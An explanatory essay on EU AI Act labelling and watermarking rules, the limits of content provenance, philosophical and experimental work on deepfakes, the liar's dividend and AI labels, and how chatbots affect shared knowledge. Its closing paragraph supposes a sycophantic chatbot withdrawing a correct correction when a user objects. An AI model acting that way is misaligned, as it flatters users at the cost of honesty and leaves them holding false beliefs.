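| Providers | Let people know that they are interacting with AI | When it is obvious |
| Providers | Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Source code, standard editing, some industrial uses |
| Deployers | Visibly or audibly label deepfakes | Lighter rules for evident art, fiction and satire |
| Deployers | Label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text under human review or editorial control, for which someone takes responsibility |

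People who use AI for non-professional purposes are exempt from the labelling duties. A deployer who publishes a deepfake can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act shortly beforehand, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were already on the market (Council of the EU, 2026). Nobody has to label content generated before 2 August.

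The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is more specific. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the code, explains that companies that sign the code must normally add both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to generated content. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer on a web page, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs neither.

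Signatories must also offer free tools for detecting their marks. For now, they may restrict the tools for plain text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because text watermarks are less reliable. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to check plain text, where hallucinations are most common. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn.

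The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies, but the Digital Omnibus notes that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and create no legal presumption that a signatory has met its obligations.

The rules probably won't fix every step of the chain that Indicator tested. One measure in the code, quoted by IPTC (2026), has signatories keep existing marks, where feasible, when someone feeds marked content into their AI systems. That measure doesn't cover a social network that strips the record from an ordinary upload. Indicator's audit also predates the rules, so a new audit would be needed to measure their effect.

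The exception for reviewed text makes a missing label ambiguous. A person may have written the article, a model may have written it and an editor approved it, or the publisher may have broken the law. The Commission doesn't count a spelling check as review. But Freshfields points out that the code asks publishers to name whoever is responsible and document their procedures, without recording each review, so there may be no record of whether anyone checked a particular article.

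### A true record of a false claim

These tools could all work correctly and still not catch a false claim. An online glossary might carry a valid record of which model wrote its entry on PGGB, which editor published it and when, along with proof that nobody had changed it since. If the entry wrongly expanded the acronym as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the record would still be valid.

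The same is true of pictures. A signed photograph of a real flood can appear above a story about a different flood, and a camera will also sign a picture of a staged scene. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns that some of C2PA's supporters have overstated what it can do, and that policymakers and the public may trust it too much as a result. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) states that valid provenance data doesn't prove that content is true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

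Knowing the origin of content is still useful if the reader knows how reliable the source is. Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 13% of the difficult questions it attempted on AA-Omniscience, so a reader who learned that it had written a hard glossary entry would have reason to check it. That figure can't identify which entries are wrong, and an "AI-generated" label that doesn't name the model is even less informative, because it covers both accurate and inaccurate systems.

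A signature is most valuable when the signer has authority over the fact in question. A signed page from the Production Guild of Great Britain would be excellent evidence of what its initials stand for. If courts signed their judgments, invented cases would be easy to expose, but a lawyer would still have to read a real judgment to find out whether it supports the argument.

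## Effects on trust and shared knowledge

Readers can misjudge information in two opposite ways, which Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls credulity and cynicism. Someone looking up PGGB could be credulous by believing a chatbot that expands it as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", or cynical by dismissing the correct answer on the Production Guild of Great Britain's own website because so much online text is machine-made. The same person can make both mistakes, for example by accepting a chatbot's answer unchecked and then rejecting a genuine video of a politician they admire.

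### Why less trust isn't always better

People who trust everything online a little less may reject true claims as well as false ones. The table compares three readers of 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. The numbers are invented.

| Reader | True claims believed (of 80) | False claims believed (of 20) | Judged correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| More sceptical of everything | 56 | 6 | 70 |
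| Better at telling them apart | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The sceptical reader believes a smaller share of both the true and the false claims, by 20 percentage points in each case. This reader avoids four false beliefs but misses 16 true ones, so the extra scepticism is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than four times as much harm as a missed truth. That may be so for drug doses, but it probably isn't for most news. If half the claims had been false, the trusting and sceptical readers would each have judged 70 correctly.

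A fall in average trust is therefore neither good nor bad news until somebody measures belief in true and false claims separately.

### Recordings that carry less information

Philosophers developed much of the argument about distrust in relation to video, before chatbots became popular. Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes, which are realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. *Real Fakes*, an article on the philosophy of online misinformation, explains his comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is an excellent sign of venom where only coral snakes live, but a weaker one where king snakes live too, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

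On this account, the information a video carries about an event depends on the ratio

P(video | the event happened) / P(video | it didn't happen)

Suppose the other evidence gives a 20% chance that a minister took a bribe, and a video of the bribe would turn up in 30% of cases where the minister took it and 1% of cases where the minister didn't. The video is then 30 times as likely if the minister took the bribe, and seeing it raises the probability to about 88%. If easily made fakes raise the 1% to 10%, the video is only 3 times as likely, and seeing it raises the probability to only about 43%. Even if the video is genuine, Fallis would say that a viewer who believes it might still not *know* that the minister took the bribe, because believing such videos is no longer reliable enough.

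*Real Fakes* points out that only relevant and convincing fakes should count against video evidence. Most deepfakes are pornographic, so they do little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician's speech. A clumsy fake matters only for viewers who can't recognise it.

The same ratio applies to text. A reference with a volume and page number used to be good evidence that a work existed, because few people bothered to invent one. Chatbots invent references without intending to deceive, but this affects the ratio in the same way as deliberate fabrication.

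### Recordings as a check on testimony

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) focuses more on how recordings support testimony, meaning what other people tell us, than on what a single video proves. Most knowledge comes from testimony, and relying on it is reasonable partly because speakers risk their reputations if they lie or talk about things they don't understand.

Recordings support testimony in two ways. Sometimes they correct it directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, in Rini's view, the possibility that somebody filmed a public event makes people describe it more carefully.

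Rini mainly fears that viewers will stop treating any recording as decisive, even if deepfakes rarely fool them. Rini imagines a series of "backstop crises" in which a damaging tape appears, the politician calls it a deepfake, experts argue for weeks, and opinion divides along party lines. After enough of these, speakers would have little reason to fear being recorded, and a recording would be no better as evidence than a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it.

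In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video months after a stroke. The video was probably real, but some opponents claimed that a machine had generated it and that he was dead. The accusation had contributed to a failed coup by the time he reappeared in public.

Rini argues that losing confidence in video and sound would be more disturbing than losing confidence in photographs, because video and sound feel more like reality than a still picture does. This answers the objection that people were doctoring photographs long before Photoshop and trust in photographs survived. Deepfakes can also make it less useful to check a doubtful recording against a second one of the same event, because software that made the first can make another that agrees with it.

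### Trust in whoever stands behind the picture

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, notes that Fallis and Rini predict different kinds of loss. Fallis expects video to remain the same kind of source but become somewhat weaker. Rini expects watching a video to change from something like seeing an event to something like hearing about it.

Habgood-Coote doubts that people ever relied on recordings alone. Someone who believes a press photograph also relies on the rules that photographers and editors follow and the penalties for breaking them. Similarly, trusting a thermometer means trusting the people who designed, made and maintained it. On this view, deceptive deepfakes do harm, as doctored photographs did before them, and better detection software is only part of the remedy. The bribery example supports this view. If the video comes from a newspaper that checks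 its footage and would suffer badly for publishing a fake, the ratio can stay high however many fakes circulate elsewhere.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) accepts that fakes reduce the information in videos but denies that the threat is serious. In nature, a signal can remain reliable when faking it is difficult or puts the faker at a disadvantage, when other animals punish cheats, or when the sender and receiver have the same interests. Trusting a signal can be worthwhile even if it is usually false, provided the mistakes do little harm. If most fakes showed cats in funny situations, for example, believing them would do viewers little harm. Fakes also depend on honest recordings, because nobody would bother to make fakes if viewers stopped believing videos.

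The argument that convincing fakes are difficult to make is much weaker now. In 2022 the paper could still maintain that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skills and a lot of good footage. Now a short prompt can produce pictures that many people fail to recognise as synthetic. The paper does accept that a signal may fail once faking it is as easy as sending it honestly. The threat of punishment still deters professional photographers, but it has little effect on people who post anonymously.

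So rather than distrust every recording, people are more likely to trust recordings mainly when they know who vouches for them. This would help established broadcasters, but a bystander who films a crime on a phone would find it harder to be believed, because a stranger has no reputation to lose.

### The liar's dividend

If viewers know that fakes exist, someone caught doing wrong can benefit from calling the evidence fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022.

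Participants learned about one of four real scandals, each involving a politician's offensive remarks, from a written report or a video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true. Another blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally behind the politician.

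When the reports were written, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no response in the combined experiments. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response refused to support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. The claims also increased support among some people from the opposing party, and they were more effective than an apology.

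Three of the four tests involving video found no significant benefit. The exception was in November 2022, when the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, the share of people who hadn't heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But an election had also just taken place, which may have made people more partisan, and the participants came from a different survey company.

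These results fit Fallis's account, since written reports were always easier to fake than video. They give less support to Rini's prediction of spreading distrust, because the false claims generally didn't lower trust in the media. One experiment with a clearer question did find that fewer people believed the politician had made the remarks, 35% or 36% compared with 44%.

The experiments show that politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation, but not how much of that benefit depends on the existence of fakes. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and the researchers report only that claiming misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial. A direct test would vary how common people think fakes are and see whether the benefit grows. The video results predate today's generators, so video may now protect less against such false claims than it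 did in 2021.

### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

Labels meant to help readers judge content can also lower belief in true claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each American participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. People wrote some of the headlines and ChatGPT wrote the others, and the researchers labeled some of each as AI-generated.

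Participants rated headlines with this label as less accurate and were less inclined to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. The effect was small, at 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for labeling headlines as false. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

The second experiment tested why the label lowered belief. The label had no such effect on participants who read that "AI-generated" meant that AI had improved the wording or written a first draft. It lowered belief only among those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and among those who got no explanation. People seem to assume that AI did all the work unless they are told otherwise.

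For a reader deciding what to believe, the plain label works like the general scepticism in the second row of the table. A label that identifies false claims would be more useful, but somebody has to check the claims first.

Labelling some items as AI-generated can also change how people judge the rest. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues on labelling AI-generated images. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled ones. People were treating an image's origin as evidence about the claim it illustrated.

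*Unspectacular Feed* also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. Writers who expect this reaction have a reason not to disclose their AI use, so labels would appear mainly on the work of honest writers.

Labeling a message as AI-generated does not always make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a survey experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Crediting the message to an AI rather than a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

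This result may differ from Altay and Gilardi's because the two studies used different kinds of text. Readers can weigh an argument for paying athletes without knowing who wrote it, but they have to take a headline about an unfamiliar event largely on trust. Neither study tested this explanation, and the effect on headlines was small.

### What surveys can show

Many people worried about false news before chatbots arrived. In a 2019 survey cited by Schiff and colleagues, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. More recent surveys measured how many people use chatbots for news (Reuters Institute, 2026) and how many employees trust AI output without checking it (KPMG).

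None of these figures shows that AI has changed how much people trust the news. Chatbots spread through most countries at about the same time, alongside wars, elections and politicians' attacks on journalists, so there is no similar population without chatbots to compare. Even if chatbot users trust newspapers less, that may be because people who already distrusted newspapers went looking for an alternative.

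Averages can also hide large changes. If a tenth of the population stops trusting the news and another tenth starts, the national figure stays the same. And a survey that measures only whether people trust the news doesn't distinguish the sceptical reader in the table from the discerning one.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen people a chatbot for several months, leaving others to their usual sources, and then testing how many true and false reports each group believes.

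### Careless speech

Shared knowledge could get worse even if trust stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell fear this slow, collective harm from "careless speech", their term for confident answers with small inaccuracies, missing context or false certainty.

Consider the 26-week dulaglutide trial, which one model turned into a general statement that the drug is safe and effective. Suppose each retelling of a finding has a 10% chance of dropping an important limit such as the length of the trial. After five retellings, perhaps through a summary, a blog post, another chatbot's answer, an essay and a leaflet, the chance that the limit has disappeared is

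1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Nobody in this chain has lied, and each step was probably fine. A careful reader who compares the leaflet with the essay may find that they agree, because the limit was lost at an earlier step. People also drop caveats, but one chatbot model's tendency to drop them can affect a great many chains at once.

Wachter and colleagues examined whether European law already requires companies to make their language models' output truthful. They found only limited duties in particular sectors and proposed a broader one, drawing on the standards expected of science, education, libraries and archives. Defamation law, for example, can help a person falsely accused of a crime in a chatbot's output, but it does not cover a one-sided history of philosophy, because such an account does not defame anyone.

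No company could meet a duty to be right every time, so a workable duty would have to concern the care a company takes. It might require companies to test their models, show sources and uncertainty, and correct known faults. Even then, heavy penalties for errors could lead companies to make their chatbots refuse difficult questions, which wouldn't help someone who can't afford a lawyer.

A more troubling objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. This is manageable for the dose of a common drug but dangerous for a disputed election or a war in progress, where a government with the power to punish false answers could use that power against its critics. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide how companies align their models with the truth. That is better than leaving the decision to a ministry or the companies, but a majority can also be wrong, and many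 historical questions have no settled answer.

The case for a duty is strongest where professionals already agree on a standard, as in much of medicine, and where outsiders can check a claim, for example by confirming that a cited source exists and supports it. The case is weakest for omissions, because a regulator who sampled a chatbot's answers about the self and found that they leave out Buddhist philosophy would still have to decide how much of it a fair answer needs.

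### Who pays for checking

Ferrara argues that cheap synthetic content imposes an "epistemic tax", the extra work of establishing what happened and who said what. The examples range from an employee in Hong Kong who transferred large sums after a video meeting with fake colleagues to routine expense fraud. Reports from 2025 describe a rise in AI-generated receipts for expenses that employees never paid, with realistic logos and signs of wear.

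Most of this burden falls on honest people. Suppose a company receives 10,000 receipts a year, 1% of them fake, and spends three minutes checking each. It spends 500 hours a year on checks, 495 of them on genuine receipts. If the company asks for extra proof, honest employees have to provide it too.

Ferrara argues more broadly that societies may reasonably start to discount digital evidence altogether, and that verification will become a privilege. The paper supports this with cases chosen to illustrate different mechanisms. They show that the problem is real, but not how common it is or whether checking has got worse overall. The paper also makes testable predictions, including that corrections will take longer to take hold and that more public figures will dismiss evidence as fake. AI makes some checks easier, such as looking up references, but it may make it harder to decide whether a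 photograph is genuine.

The burden is likely to be uneven. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that people can be wronged as knowers, for example when they are disbelieved because of prejudice. In Flint, Michigan, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

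Kay and colleagues argue that generative AI can add to such wrongs in four ways. Models can repeat prejudice from their training data, and people can deliberately use them to produce more. Models can also lack the concepts needed to understand a group's experience, or give some people worse access to information than others.

Unequal access to ways of checking output is a particular concern for speakers of languages with little text online, who may also encounter more errors. A model is more likely to get a fact wrong if the fact appears rarely or never in its training data, and a search in one of these languages will find fewer pages that could correct the error. There may be no fact-checking organisation that works in the language, and readers may not know English well enough to use one that works in English.

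Kay and colleagues argue from examples, so the size of this disadvantage is uncertain. A fair comparison must also include the information people had before chatbots. A chatbot that translates medical advice imperfectly could still leave someone better informed if the alternative was a rumour or no advice at all.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

People's trust in chatbots makes chatbot errors dangerous, but it also allows chatbots to correct people's mistakes. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated news headlines after seeing ChatGPT's verdicts, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Their ratings followed the verdicts closely. Political views made some difference, but when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate, ratings fell sharply even among participants whose side it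 favoured.

This result is encouraging because people often resist corrections that hurt their own party. But it is stronger evidence that chatbots can influence people than that they can correct people's beliefs, since participants might have followed wrong verdicts just as readily. Whether such influence helps depends on the chatbot's accuracy and on which beliefs people ask about.

Suppose someone holds 900 true beliefs and 100 false ones and asks a chatbot about all of them. The chatbot judges 90% of each kind correctly, and the person gives up half the beliefs it disagrees with. It will disagree with 90 of the false beliefs and 90 of the true ones, so the person gives up 45 of each. If the chatbot instead judges 98% of each kind correctly, the person gives up 49 false beliefs and only 9 true ones.

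Asking only about doubtful matters also helps. Someone who asks the less accurate chatbot about 100 false beliefs and 100 true ones gives up 45 of the false beliefs and 5 of the true ones.

Chatbots are well suited to correcting old, widely debunked falsehoods, such as the foreign propaganda that they mostly rejected in tests by NPR and NewsGuard. They are less reliable on new rumours that nobody has checked. A person with a firm false belief is also likely to object to a correction, and a sycophantic chatbot may then withdraw it. Chatbots might therefore correct such people much less often than calculated above.
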